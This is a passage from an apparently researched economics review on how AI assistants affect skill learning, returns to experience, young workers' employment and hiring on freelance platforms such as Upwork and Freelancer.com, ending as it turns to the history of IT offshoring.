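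Yao also describes a three-month experiment with practising patent lawyers, whose work is closer to the kind this debate is about. Lawyers wrote better drafts with AI. On a later task without it, senior lawyers who had used AI outperformed seniors who hadn't, but junior lawyers showed no average gain. More of the juniors who had used AI did well than in the comparison group, but more also did badly. The researchers, Autor and colleagues, think AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others. If this holds elsewhere, AI could raise the experience premium even in a job where it improves everyone's drafts.

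### Programmers in contests that ban AI

Yao's own study covers years of practice rather than hours or months, following 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Anyone can practise there, and nothing stops them from using AI. Some of these users also reached the finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), where teams of three work under supervision without AI, or the finals of a similar contest for school students.

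Yao's theory is that a person's unaided skill *z* depends on the effort *e* that she puts into practice and on how much AI she uses, *a*:

*z* = *L*(*e*, *a*), with *L*(0, *a*) = 0

AI helps people learn more from the effort they make, but people who make no effort learn nothing, even with AI. Two programmers can therefore submit the same AI-assisted solutions and end up with very different skills, depending on how much effort each made.

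Codeforces doesn't record whether people use AI, so Yao looked for likely traces of it: more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per problem and fewer quick retries. Among users who had not reached the finals of either contest, those whose traces were one standard deviation stronger gained about 18 fewer rating points after ChatGPT's release, or roughly 6 percent of the average gain. Among finalists there was no clear relationship. Among ICPC finalists who started competing after Copilot's release in 2021, those whose practice showed a larger increase in these traces tended to be on higher-scoring teams, though chance would produce a relationship this strong about one time in eighteen.

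Yao's explanation is that the qualifying rounds, which also ban AI, keep out people who let it do their practice for them, so the finalists who use AI are mostly people who learn from it.

That is plausible, but programmers who simply get better also solve more problems on the first attempt. The newer ICPC finalists started with much lower ratings than earlier ones and had more room to improve, which could explain why their traces and scores rose together. Improvement doesn't explain the other users' slower progress as easily, but that effect is small, and Codeforces ratings come from unsupervised contests in which some people probably used AI.

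### Effort, answers and time

The harmful and helpful cases differ most clearly in whether the tool gives people answers. The Turkish experiment is the best evidence because Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned students to two versions of the same model. In the other studies, people chose whether to ask for answers or explanations. Fan points out that no experiment has randomly varied how much of the thinking people do themselves, so this explanation fits the results well but is unproven.

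People can still learn when AI gives them an answer. In Argentina, people who relied heavily on the assistant did substantially better in the follow-up, but only if they had also worked hard on the main task. The support workers who followed suggestions most closely seem to have learned the most. Unlike the programmers who pasted in code for Trio, they had to read each suggestion, decide whether to send it and deal with the customer's reply. They also met similar problems repeatedly, so a good suggestion worked as an example for next time.

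Withholding answers isn't enough either. Fan describes a semester-long trial with 329 students. Those who received direct advice on their work had about three times the odds of revising it compared with those who received only questions that prompted them to reflect. A beginner who doesn't know what is wrong may be unable to do much with a hint.

The effect of time spent using AI is less clear. Liu and colleagues found harm after about ten minutes and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found learning after months, but those studies also differed in the task, the stakes and the kind of help. The tests also varied, from support workers doing their usual job during AI outages to Shen and Tamkin's programmers finding faults in unfamiliar code. A worker could get faster at routine cases and still be unable to explain why an unusual answer is wrong.

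No randomised study has yet followed people in ordinary jobs for several years and measured what they can do without AI. Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years but could not reliably separate AI's effect from other changes, and Yao had to infer who used AI. Nearly all of this evidence concerns assistants rather than agents, and many of those assistants were based on models that are now old. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more, because people would no longer even have to work out what to ask.

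Employers could find out whether their checkers are getting worse by switching the AI tool off on randomly chosen days for a randomly chosen half of their staff, starting before anyone has used it much. The Polish centres' system already switched off automatically on some days. Employers would lose some output on the days when the tool was off.

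## Payroll and wage data

If AI made beginners almost as good as their experienced colleagues, employers would have less reason to pay extra for experience. American wage data show no drop in this extra pay for people in the first decades of their careers. Hiring has changed more than pay. In the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of young workers has fallen behind, although economists disagree about how much of the gap is due to AI.

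### Whether experience still pays

In *Practice Makes Perfect*, Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero (2026) estimated how much an extra year of experience adds to pay and whether that changed after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They used about 656,000 wage reports from a US government household survey, covering 2018 to June 2026. They compared the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI, such as software developers and lawyers, with the least exposed quarter, such as truck drivers and waiters.

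In the exposed occupations, the value of an extra year rose by 0.26 percentage points for people three years out of school and fell by 0.12 points for people 25 years out. At 15 years there was no clear change. These estimates imply that the return to a year of experience changed by roughly

Δ*r*(*X*) = 0.053 − 0.0173(*X* − 15)

percentage points, where *X* is the number of years since leaving school. Adding up the yearly changes shows how pay moved relative to a new entrant's. It rose by about 2.7 percent for somebody with 15 years of experience and 2.4 percent for somebody with 25, and fell only for people with more than about 36 years. Before ChatGPT, workers with 25 years of experience earned about 31 percent more than those with 5. That gap has since widened by about 1 percent, which could be chance.

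Experienced workers' pay advantage grew because beginners lost more. In exposed occupations, graduates with 15 years of experience earned about 3 percent less than the trend in other occupations would predict, while new graduates earned about 6 percent less. An extra year of schooling added about 6.9 percent to pay in these occupations instead of 7.5 percent.

Levy Yeyati and colleagues suggest that AI cheaply supplies the codified knowledge that schools teach, which makes judgment learned on the job more valuable. They also suggest that some veterans lose out because part of what they know concerns ways of working that AI has replaced. The wage data fit this explanation but can't separate these effects. The results barely changed when the analysis allowed earlier returns to schooling and experience to differ by occupation, and a test that dated the change to the start of the pandemic found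 no effect. But occupations such as law and truck driving differ in many ways besides AI exposure, and years since leaving school are only a rough measure of experience in an occupation.

Davis, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, used the experience premiums he had calculated to examine whether AI exposure affects wages differently in occupations where experience is worth more. Across all 205 occupations, AI exposure had no relationship with wage growth after 2022, but a relationship appeared once he accounted for the experience premium.

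| Occupation's experience premium | Change in wage growth when AI exposure is one standard deviation higher |
|---|---|
| None | −0.28 percentage points |
| 40 percent (the median) | −0.05 percentage points, could be chance |
| Higher than in 90 percent of occupations | +0.2 percentage points |

Davis's explanation is that some tasks, such as applying textbook knowledge, are the expert part of a new graduate's job but the routine part of her boss's. AI that does those tasks replaces the graduate and frees the boss for harder work. In jobs where experience is worth little, AI can replace both.

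Davis concludes that the returns to experience are rising in exposed occupations, but his calculation treats each occupation's premium as fixed, so it can't show a rise. Average pay also goes up when firms hire fewer beginners, even if nobody gets a raise. If experienced workers earn twice as much as beginners, a fall in beginners from 20 to 15 percent of an occupation's workers raises average pay by 2.8 percent. If they earn only 10 percent more, the same fall raises it by 0.5 percent. A decline in junior hiring alone could therefore produce some of Davis's pattern.

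### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence of such a fall comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025; revised August 2026), which uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers. Its main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by AI exposure, using ratings of how much a language model could help with each task.

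Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. If employment in the exposed groups had grown at the same rate as in the others, it would have been 1.10 times its starting level instead of 0.89 times, a shortfall of 19 percent. The same calculation gave 15 percent in July 2025. The figures of 13 and 16 percent in earlier versions of the study were calculated differently, so they don't belong in the same series.

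Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10 percent, and total employment in the sample also grew. The gap among young workers opened because firms hired fewer of them, not because firms dismissed them more often from exposed jobs. Their departures fell at least as much in exposed jobs as in other jobs.

*Young workers' employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure* (Atkinson and Yamco) found the same thing in a government survey. Fewer young people were moving into exposed jobs from outside the workforce, for example after finishing their studies. Even if every missing job had left somebody unemployed, the national unemployment rate would have risen by only 0.1 percentage points.

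Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little sign that base pay had adjusted. Among people who stayed with the same employer, pay grew a little more slowly in jobs exposed to AI, but this was true at all ages. Starting pay had no clear relationship with AI exposure for young recruits, and rose slightly faster in exposed jobs for older ones. This is hard to reconcile with the losses that Levy Yeyati and colleagues estimate for beginners. Base pay leaves out bonuses, commissions and shares, which matter most in many exposed occupations, so the payroll study could have missed some of the change. Employers are also slow to cut wages and may find it easier to hire fewer people.

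How people use AI seems to matter. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data on whether people handed tasks over to its model Claude or used it to help with them. For workers aged 22 to 25, each standard deviation increase in handing tasks over was associated with about 10 percent lower employment growth. This association weakened steadily with age. For workers in their forties, more use of AI for help was associated with slightly faster employment growth.

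They also scored occupations on codified knowledge, mainly by the formal education required, and on tacit knowledge, mainly by the work experience and on-the-job training required. Entry-level employment grew more slowly in occupations with high codified scores, while employment of mid-career and senior workers grew faster in occupations with high tacit scores. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation eliminates the first result but not the second.

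### How well the payroll result holds up

Education causes a similar problem for the study's main finding. Nearly all highly exposed occupations employ more graduates than the least exposed ones do, so anything that hurt young graduates would look like an effect of AI. The table compares the most and least exposed fifths of occupations for workers aged 22 to 25.

| Data and period | Difference in employment growth |
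|---|---|
| ADP payrolls, November 2022 to June 2026 | −18 points |
| The same, adjusted for share of graduates | −9 points |
| ADP payrolls, 2022 to 2024 | −13 points |
| Census Bureau survey, 2022 to 2024 | −2 points (range −5.5 to +1.1) |

If AI replaces what graduates learn at university, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect, so 18 points is the better figure. The adjusted figure of 9 points is better if the pandemic damaged graduates' education or their job market. The gap between ADP and the census survey is harder to explain. Their results are similar for professional, information and financial services, where both show a difference of more than 20 points, and differ mainly for education, health and public administration. The payroll result may therefore be about right for much office work but too large for the economy as a whole.

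In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the revision, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) acknowledge another weakness. Estimates that allow for changes in each firm's overall hiring still point the same way, but they now depend more on the choice of method.

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, checked the decline in two public sources. They measured how far young workers' employment in exposed jobs fell behind, after subtracting the same comparison for older workers. In employers' records from 21 states, the shortfall was about 16 percent by the end of 2025. In the household survey, it was about 12 percent. When they gave every combination of occupation, state and month equal weight, that estimate shrank to 2 percent, and the true shortfall could be zero.

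A bigger problem for an AI explanation is that shortfalls also followed earlier recessions. Using the same list of exposed industries, Meng and Chen found a shortfall of about 15 percent after the 2001 recession and about 18 percent after the 2008–09 recession, neither of which chatbots can explain. The recent episode may still differ, because exposed industries also shed older workers in the earlier recessions. This time, older workers' employment in those industries seems to have risen slightly, though the estimate is imprecise.

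### Firms that use AI and firms that don't

Testing whether the firms that cut junior hiring were the ones using AI requires comparing firms rather than occupations. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) did this in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, using LinkedIn profiles and job advertisements from more than 280,000 American companies. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so. These were 3.7 percent of the firms but had about 16 percent of the jobs.

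From 2015 to 2022, junior employment followed the same path at firms that adopted AI as at other firms. According to the May 2026 version of the study, it then fell by about 9 percent at adopters relative to other firms in six quarters. Senior employment continued on its earlier trend. Fewer junior staff left adopters than before, but junior hiring fell by more than departures did. Within these firms, junior employment fell more in occupations more exposed to AI.

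Humlum and Vestergaard reached a different conclusion in Denmark. Their latest survey, in late 2024, covered 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations exposed to AI. Early-career employment had fallen in several of these occupations, as in America, but it had fallen no more at workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots than at others. Even the largest effect consistent with their estimates would explain less than a quarter of the national decline.

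The two studies define adoption differently. The Danish study counts workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, as about 43 percent did. The other counts firms that hired a specialist to change how they work, which takes much more commitment. Firms that expect AI to improve may also hire fewer beginners before they adopt it. In that case, comparing adopters with other firms would understate AI's effect, as Humlum and Vestergaard recognise. Studies of Copilot also conflict. Raymond and Dillon found that it reduced junior hiring, but Meng and Chen cite research by Baird and colleagues in which firms that adopted it hired more entry-level software engineers.

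The Danish records are more informative about pay. Workers who used chatbots earned more than similar colleagues who didn't, by about 9 percent if their employer encouraged chatbot use and 4 percent if not, but they already earned that much more before ChatGPT was released. Since then, even people who used chatbots every day, or who said they saved over an hour a day, have had no clear gain in earnings. Most users put the time they saved into other tasks, and some took on new tasks, such as checking AI output.

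Chatbot users in Denmark were more likely than non-users to have changed occupation, especially into IT support and office work, where employers don't require a particular qualification. AI may be giving these people enough expertise to get in, which would be a form of levelling in the labour market. But the causation may also run the other way, because people who have just started a new job may find a chatbot especially useful. The earnings of users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of AI, since changing jobs often brings a raise anyway.

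### Rival explanations

The US central bank began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and firms that face higher borrowing costs often stop hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues added a measure of each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, as Iscenko and Millet (2026), critics of the AI explanation, had suggested. The estimated decline for young workers hardly changed. Construction and similar jobs are the most sensitive to interest rates, and AI can do little of that work. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) had already argued in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that interest rates affect employment overall but don't explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more.

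This reply is good but incomplete, because the sensitivity measure uses data from before 2020 and mostly captures effects on the production of goods. It may therefore miss how the 2022 rate increases affected software firms or banks. Hosseini and Lichtinger tested whether junior employment at adopting firms responds unusually strongly to surprise changes in interest rates, and found no evidence that it does. The strongest evidence against the interest-rate explanation may be that the gap for young workers kept widening long after rates had peaked.

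Another possible explanation is that firms hired too many people during the pandemic and then stopped hiring. In the payroll data, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall, which reversed the earlier rise, had happened by November 2022. The remaining 17 took relative employment below its 2018–19 level, which the end of a hiring boom doesn't explain by itself. Excluding technology firms or computer occupations also changes the main result little.

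Brynjolfsson and colleagues use the same check to answer an objection about tax. From 2022, American firms could no longer deduct the full cost of research and development, including software development, in the year they spent the money. This made programmers more expensive to employ. The tax change could explain some of the fall in junior programming jobs, but it could hardly explain a fall among customer-service staff.

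Remote work is harder to rule out. It may make it more difficult to train beginners, and it spread through many of the same occupations as AI. Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and job advertisements and found that accounting for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis as closely as they could with payroll data and still found the link. They think the difference comes from the data.

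Offshoring could also be responsible. A firm that hires a graduate in Bangalore instead of one in Boston reduces junior employment in American payroll records, whether or not it uses AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that young workers also fell behind in exposed jobs that people can't easily do from home, so offshoring is probably not the only cause. But those jobs include bookkeeping, which firms have long sent abroad. AI could also contribute to offshoring by making the graduate in Bangalore good enough to hire. Payroll data from one country can't show how much offshoring contributed, and Raymond and Dillon's estimate for hiring in India was too imprecise to help.

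Finally, the decline may have started too early for AI use to have caused it. Hosseini and Lichtinger date it to the first months of 2023, when few firms had done much with ChatGPT. They suggest that employers reduced hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over soon, because it is easier not to hire someone than to dismiss them later. By then, companies had begun to mention AI more often in calls with investors, and some publicly linked hiring decisions to it. Hosseini and Lichtinger can't test this explanation directly with their data. If it is right, and employers expected too much of AI, some junior hiring should come back.

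None of these alternative explanations easily accounts for the whole pattern, in which young workers fall behind most where people hand tasks over to AI. But several could each explain part of it, and the estimates don't show how much of the rest is due to AI.

### Why levelling doesn't protect beginners' jobs

Beginners gain the most from AI assistants in many experiments, yet employers seem to want fewer beginners. Both can be true because experiments give every participant work to do, while an employer can decide that the tool has made some jobs unnecessary.

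Hosseini and Lichtinger describe three ways AI affects demand for junior workers. It takes over some of their tasks completely. It makes them faster at the rest, so a firm needs fewer of them for the same work. It may also let them do tasks that used to require a senior, and only this third effect creates work for them.

| | Units of junior work | Units per junior | Juniors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
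| Before AI | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| AI makes each junior a third faster | 100 | 13.3 | 7.5 |
| AI also does 30 units by itself | 70 | 13.3 | 5.25 |
| Juniors also take on 20 units of senior work | 90 | 13.3 | 6.75 |

Suppose a firm's ten juniors produce 100 units of work, and AI lets each of them produce a third more. An experiment that compared a junior with a senior colleague might well find that AI narrows the gap between them, but the firm would need about a quarter fewer juniors to do the same work. To keep all ten, it would need 33 more units of junior work, either from new customers attracted by lower prices or from tasks that seniors give up.

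After 2023, tasks that AI can do became less common in advertisements for junior jobs at the firms Hosseini and Lichtinger studied. Tasks typical of senior jobs did not noticeably move into those advertisements. The first effect therefore seems stronger than the third so far. Beginners equipped with AI would threaten seniors' pay mainly by taking over their work, so the lack of such a shift also helps explain why the experience premium hasn't fallen.

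In experiments, the gap between beginners and experts may narrow partly because the AI does the whole task. In *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) reviewed the experiments and found that more than 70 percent used simple, well-defined tasks. In those tasks, some participants just submitted what the AI had written. A beginner who does this scores almost as well as an expert, but her employer could get the same text from the AI without her.

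Wage records cover only people who have jobs. A graduate who could have found a job with a low starting salary in 2021, but can't find one in 2026, is missing from the 2026 comparison of beginners' and experienced workers' pay, so the measured experience premium leaves out her lost income.

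## Hiring and prices on global freelance platforms

A client who posts a job on Upwork or Freelancer.com may soon get bids from workers in Lahore, Manila and Chicago, each showing a price next to the worker's skills and reviews. Most jobs are short, so clients can change whom they hire much faster than an employer can change its staff. If AI makes expertise less valuable or cheap labour more attractive, these platforms should be among the first places to show it.

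Workers in poorer countries already compete with workers in rich ones on global freelance platforms. In July 2023, the World Bank found that the United States, India, Pakistan and the Philippines had the largest shares of freelancers on one platform. In *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), Galdin and Silbert studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com. Before ChatGPT, 36 percent of applicants lived in India and 13 percent in Pakistan, while 34 percent of employers were in the United States and 4 percent in India.

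The platforms are not typical of offshoring, though. Employers paid about $130 million through Freelancer.com in its 2024 financial year, and the average completed job paid $334. Over 99.9 percent of the applications in Galdin and Silbert's sample came from people who had never worked for that client. A bank that has used the same supplier in Bangalore for ten years knows much more about the people it is hiring than those clients did.

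### Less work, even for good freelancers

Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for easily automated writing and coding jobs on a leading freelance platform had fallen by 21 percent relative to posts for more manual work. Posts for image creation fell by 17 percent after image generators arrived. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), a study of Bangladeshi freelancers, cites these findings from research by Demirci and colleagues.

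Teutloff and colleagues found that demand clearly rose for some skills and fell for others. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues conclude from such studies that AI tends to replace language work and complement technical work, though the 21 percent fall includes coding. They also describe research in which translators' earnings fell without a significant change in prices. That suggests earnings fell because clients were buying less human translation, not because easier work had drawn in cheaper translators.

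Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) followed individual freelancers on a large platform. In the occupations most affected by AI, freelancers got about 2 percent fewer contracts and earned about 5 percent less, according to the researchers' summary in Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer*. Earnings per contract therefore fell by about 3 percent, because either prices fell or the jobs were smaller.

A record of high-quality work did not protect freelancers from these losses. INFORMS, the study's publisher, says in its press release *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work* that top performers lost the most. That is less certain, because some of the estimates for high-quality workers could be due to chance, as del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out. But even equal losses among stronger and weaker freelancers are surprising if AI mainly competes with mediocre workers.

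Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied a freelance platform from September 2021 to August 2023 in *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*. In the kinds of work most exposed to AI, the number of jobs fell more than the number of bids, so more freelancers competed for each job. Competition grew most in programming, because ChatGPT helped freelancers from other fields move into it. They had an incentive to move, since programming jobs paid $345 on average, compared with $239 for other jobs.

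ChatGPT lowered the barrier to programming, but the freelancers who moved into it were mostly those who already had better ratings and higher earnings per bid. If AI had simply removed the need for expertise, weaker freelancers should have been at least as likely to make the move.

Some new kinds of work also appeared. *The Invisible Hand* (2025) reports that jobs involving generative AI became more popular relative to other jobs after ChatGPT's release. Upwork told Axios that freelancers doing AI work earned over 40 percent more per hour than those doing other work (*AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study*, 2025). This comparison doesn't show how much knowing about AI is worth, because the freelancers doing AI work may have had other valuable skills.

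### How clients weigh skill against price

*Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) examines whether clients still choose freelancers for the same reasons. Siddiq and Zhang collected 201,857 Upwork profiles in March 2026 and kept the profiles of 49,610 freelancers who had started at least one contract in 2022 and listed a job category. These freelancers had 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026.

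Each Upwork profile lists an hourly rate and has three kinds of skill signal: the freelancer's description of herself, her education and past jobs, and her reputation on the platform. Siddiq and Zhang used a small language model to turn the text into numbers, so that texts with similar meanings got similar numbers. They then fitted a statistical model for each quarter to predict how many contracts each freelancer would get.

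To measure how much each part of the profile contributed to the prediction, they fitted the model with all 16 combinations of the four parts, then averaged how much adding each part changed the prediction. Statisticians call this average a *Shapley value*.

An invented example with only two parts shows the calculation. Suppose the average freelancer gets 2 contracts a quarter. For one translator, the model predicts 5 contracts from her skill signals alone, 3 from her price alone and 7 from both. The contributions are

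Skill signals: ½ × [(5 − 2) + (7 − 3)] = 3.5

Price: ½ × [(3 − 2) + (7 − 5)] = 1.5

They add up to 5, the difference between her predicted 7 contracts and the average of 2. Siddiq and Zhang did this with the logarithm of one plus the number of contracts, so that a few people with very many contracts wouldn't dominate the results.

They then compared how these contributions changed in job categories with more and less AI exposure. Translation was the most exposed, and audio production was among the least. The table shows the change after ChatGPT's release in the most exposed categories relative to unexposed ones.

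| | Whole period since ChatGPT | April 2025 to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | −7.0% | −9.6% |
| Contribution of skill signals | −7.8% | −10.1% |
| Contribution of price | +1.1% | +1.8% |
| Lead in contracts of people with stronger skill signals | −6.2% | −10.3% |
| Lead in contracts of people with higher prices | −3.2%, could be chance | −7.9% |

Siddiq and Zhang suggest that clients expect AI to even out the quality of freelancers' work, as it did in many experiments, and so care less about skill and more about price. Work shifted towards cheaper freelancers, which is evidence against another possible reason for price mattering more, that clients had started to treat a high price as a sign of quality. That should have shifted work towards expensive freelancers.

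The 7.8 percent fall is weaker evidence than it seems. As Siddiq and Zhang acknowledge, the contributions have to add up to predicted demand, so some of them must fall when demand for translators falls. A profile's text usually shows that its owner is a translator and her hourly rate does not, so the contribution of her skill signals could fall even if clients chose between translators exactly as before.

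The narrower leads are more informative because they come from comparing stronger and weaker freelancers. However, Siddiq and Zhang had only 102 job categories with which to compare levels of exposure. They tested whether chance could explain the results by shuffling the exposure scores among the categories 2,000 times. The lead of people with stronger signals changed at least as much as in the real data in 35 percent of the shuffles for the whole period and 17 percent for the final year. For price, the figures were 41 and 12 percent. Both leads narrowed this much together in only 4.4 percent of shuffles for the whole period and 0.5 percent for the final year.

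The 7.9 percent is a narrowing of the gap between cheaper and more expensive freelancers, so the shift towards cheaper freelancers doesn't mean that they got more work. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Declining Power of Your Human Capital in the Age of AI* incorrectly describes it as an increase in contracts won by less expensive workers. If the two groups were about equally large in exposed categories, contracts in the final year were down by roughly 13 percent for expensive freelancers and 6 percent for cheaper ones, relative to unexposed work.

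The data have other limits. Siddiq and Zhang had profiles and hourly rates only from March 2026, though those rates closely match what people charged before ChatGPT. People who had closed their accounts are missing. If weaker freelancers in exposed fields were more likely to leave, those who remained would be more successful, and the lead of stronger freelancers would seem to shrink. The exposure scores are also doubtful for some jobs. Graphic design scores zero and most software development about 0.05 out of 1, although Demirci and colleagues found that AI reduced demand for both images and code.

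Siddiq and Zhang measured contracts, not pay, so their results are not a direct measure of the expertise premium. A translator with excellent reviews might keep her hourly rate but have fewer clients. She would earn less, even though the gap between her rate and a beginner's had not narrowed.

### When a good application stops meaning much

Clients on these platforms usually have to judge strangers, and a carefully written application used to help them do so. Galdin and Silbert studied 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs on Freelancer.com from January 2021 to July 2024. They had a language model score each application from 0 to 18, mainly on how well it responded to the particular job.

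Before ChatGPT, applicants spent an average of about a minute and a half reading the job post and writing their application. An application one standard deviation better tailored to the job improved the chance of being hired as much as a $26 lower bid, when the average bid was $149. Applicants who spent longer wrote better-tailored applications, and when hired they were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Economists call this *signalling*. Clients could learn about applicants from their applications because writing a good one took effort that weaker or less interested workers didn't think worthwhile.

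In April 2023, Freelancer.com added a button that wrote an application automatically. Applications written with it scored 11.9 on average for tailoring, compared with 5.2 for applications before ChatGPT, and those that took the least time tended to score highest. By spring 2024, clients valued one standard deviation of tailoring at only $15, and better-tailored applications no longer predicted five-star work. Scores varied more than before, but clients could no longer learn much about a worker from them.

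To estimate what this loss of information could do, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market as it was before ChatGPT. Workers in the model differ in ability and in the time and other opportunities they give up to do the job. More able workers find it easier to write a good application, so they put more effort into writing one. Galdin and Silbert then simulated the same market without written applications.

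| | Change when applications carry no information |
|---|---|
| Hiring of the ablest fifth of workers | −19% |
| Hiring of the least able fifth | +14% |
| Average wage | −5% |
| Share of jobs filled | −1.5% |
| Total benefit to workers | −4% |
| Total benefit to employers | Up by less than 1% |

Able workers lose out partly because their costs tend to be higher, so they can't cut their prices as far. In the model, reviews do little to help employers identify able workers, since a worker's reputation, country and time of applying explain only about 3 percent of the differences in ability. Employers hire less able programmers but pay them less, so on balance employers are barely affected.

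These figures are simulated, not measured after ChatGPT's release. The simulation uses data from before language models and changes only how much employers can learn from applications, so it leaves out any help AI gives with the coding itself. It also estimates workers' ability from the effort they put into applications, not from tests of their code. In the real market, the average winning bid fell from $113 to $108, about as much as in the simulation. But the number of applications per job more than doubled, from 29 to 63, which could have lowered prices even if applications had stayed as informative as before.

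*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2026) examines how clients responded to Freelancer.com's AI button for writing applications, using 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs from January to September 2023. After the launch, the link between a tailored application and a reply from the client weakened by 52 percent. It weakened by 36 percent for applications written without the button, probably because clients couldn't tell which ones those were. Clients who had hired before discounted tailoring more than those who hadn't.

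Clients instead relied more on reputation. The link between a freelancer's reputation and getting a reply strengthened by 22 percent, though its link with getting the job did not clearly change. Cui and colleagues found no change in bids, pay, or the share of jobs that clients filled and workers completed. The predicted fall in wages had not appeared after five months, perhaps because reviews partly replaced the lost information. Relying on reviews helps established freelancers but makes it harder for newcomers to win a first job.

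### More alike, or harder to tell apart

AI could weaken the link between skill and hiring by making workers more alike in skill or by hiding the differences that remain. If workers are more alike, a client loses little by choosing the cheapest one. If AI hides the differences, she may choose the cheapest only because she can't tell who is better. A fall in the value of good applications, or a shift towards cheap workers, fits both explanations.

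| | Workers are more alike | Differences are hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored applications | Matter less | Matter less |
| Price | Matters more | Matters more |
| Reviews of past work | Matter less | Matter more |
| Quality of finished work | Similar whoever does it | Still depends on who does it |

The evidence on reviews conflicts. Siddiq and Zhang found that the contribution of reputation fell by 2.9 percent in the most exposed categories, while Cui and colleagues found that reputation mattered more for getting a reply. The method may explain part of the disagreement, since lower demand for exposed work also reduces the contribution of reputation. Timing could also matter, because Cui and colleagues' study period ended five months after the button's launch, and clients may have cared less about reviews as AI improved over the next few years.

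Ratings of finished work suggest that real differences between workers remained, at least among programmers in 2024. Galdin and Silbert found that hired workers who had spent longer on their applications were still more likely to get five stars, by almost as much as before ChatGPT. Clients could no longer see that effort in the application text. The result is based on 1,659 jobs, and a five-star rating is a crude measure of code quality. Coding tools have also improved greatly since then, so workers may be more alike now.

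Demand for expertise will probably stay lower if AI has made freelancers more alike. If it has only hidden their differences, good freelancers could win back work once clients find a better test, such as a short paid trial. Siddiq and Zhang cite research by Kokkodis and Ransbotham in which clients tried cheaper workers with weaker reputations, had bad results and then moved to more reputable ones. But clients can learn from a bad result only if they recognise it. For example, a shop owner who hires someone to build a payment page may not discover a security flaw until a customer loses money.

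### Native language and country

AI could help people who know their job well but write awkward English. *Levelling the playing field* (Wong, 2025) summarises research by Cao and Li that compared native and non-native English speakers on Upwork in the 11 months before and after ChatGPT's release. Cao and Li repeated the comparison as if ChatGPT had come out a year earlier.

| Change for non-native relative to native speakers | After ChatGPT | After the imaginary earlier release |
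|---|---|---|
| Number of jobs | +1.5% | +1.3% |
| Earnings per job | +4.0% | +2.2% |
| Total earnings | +5.5% | +3.2% |

Work was declining for both native and non-native speakers, so non-native speakers mostly lost less work than native speakers rather than gaining any. Fluent non-native speakers also found more clients in high-income countries. But non-native speakers were already catching up before ChatGPT. If they would have kept catching up at the same pace without it, ChatGPT added almost nothing to their share of jobs and about 2 percentage points to their relative earnings.

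Before chatbots were common, Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2023), in *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires*, ran an experiment with software that improved jobseekers' writing. The software improved spelling most for non-native speakers, but it didn't lead clients to hire more of them relative to native speakers, though the estimates are imprecise.

There seems to be no comparable estimate of how freelancers in each country have fared since ChatGPT. Siddiq and Zhang used each worker's country to predict contracts but did not report results by country. In the coding jobs that Galdin and Silbert studied, the share of applicants living in India fell from 36 percent before ChatGPT to 30 percent afterwards, but this figure does not cover whom clients hired. So the shift towards cheaper freelancers on Upwork may have moved work to poorer countries, or only to cheaper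 people within the same countries.

Galdin and Silbert estimated that, before ChatGPT, an applicant from South Asia had to bid about $49 less than one from an English-speaking country with equal reputation and estimated ability to have the same chance of getting the job. The estimate can't separate prejudice from real differences in quality that an application doesn't reveal. A well-tailored application was worth $26, enough to make up for about half of that gap. If clients no longer trust such applications, an able programmer in Lahore with few reviews has lost one of the main ways to show that she is better than other bidders, and may have to compete on price.

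## What the history of IT offshoring shows

No study of AI has yet run long enough to follow beginners until they become experts, but offshoring has a longer record. From the 1990s, companies in rich countries moved software and back-office work to India and the Philippines, mostly to large suppliers or their own offices there, and had to work out who would check the work.

### How the work moved

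American companies began opening their own IT offices in India in large numbers in the mid-1990s, according to *Now IT's Personal* (Tambe and Hitt, 2012). Hiring Indian suppliers became popular later in the decade, as the year 2000 approached. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they would have confused 2000 with 1900. Programmers had to correct the dates in a great deal of old code by a fixed deadline. The work suited suppliers on another continent because clients could describe it exactly and test the result.

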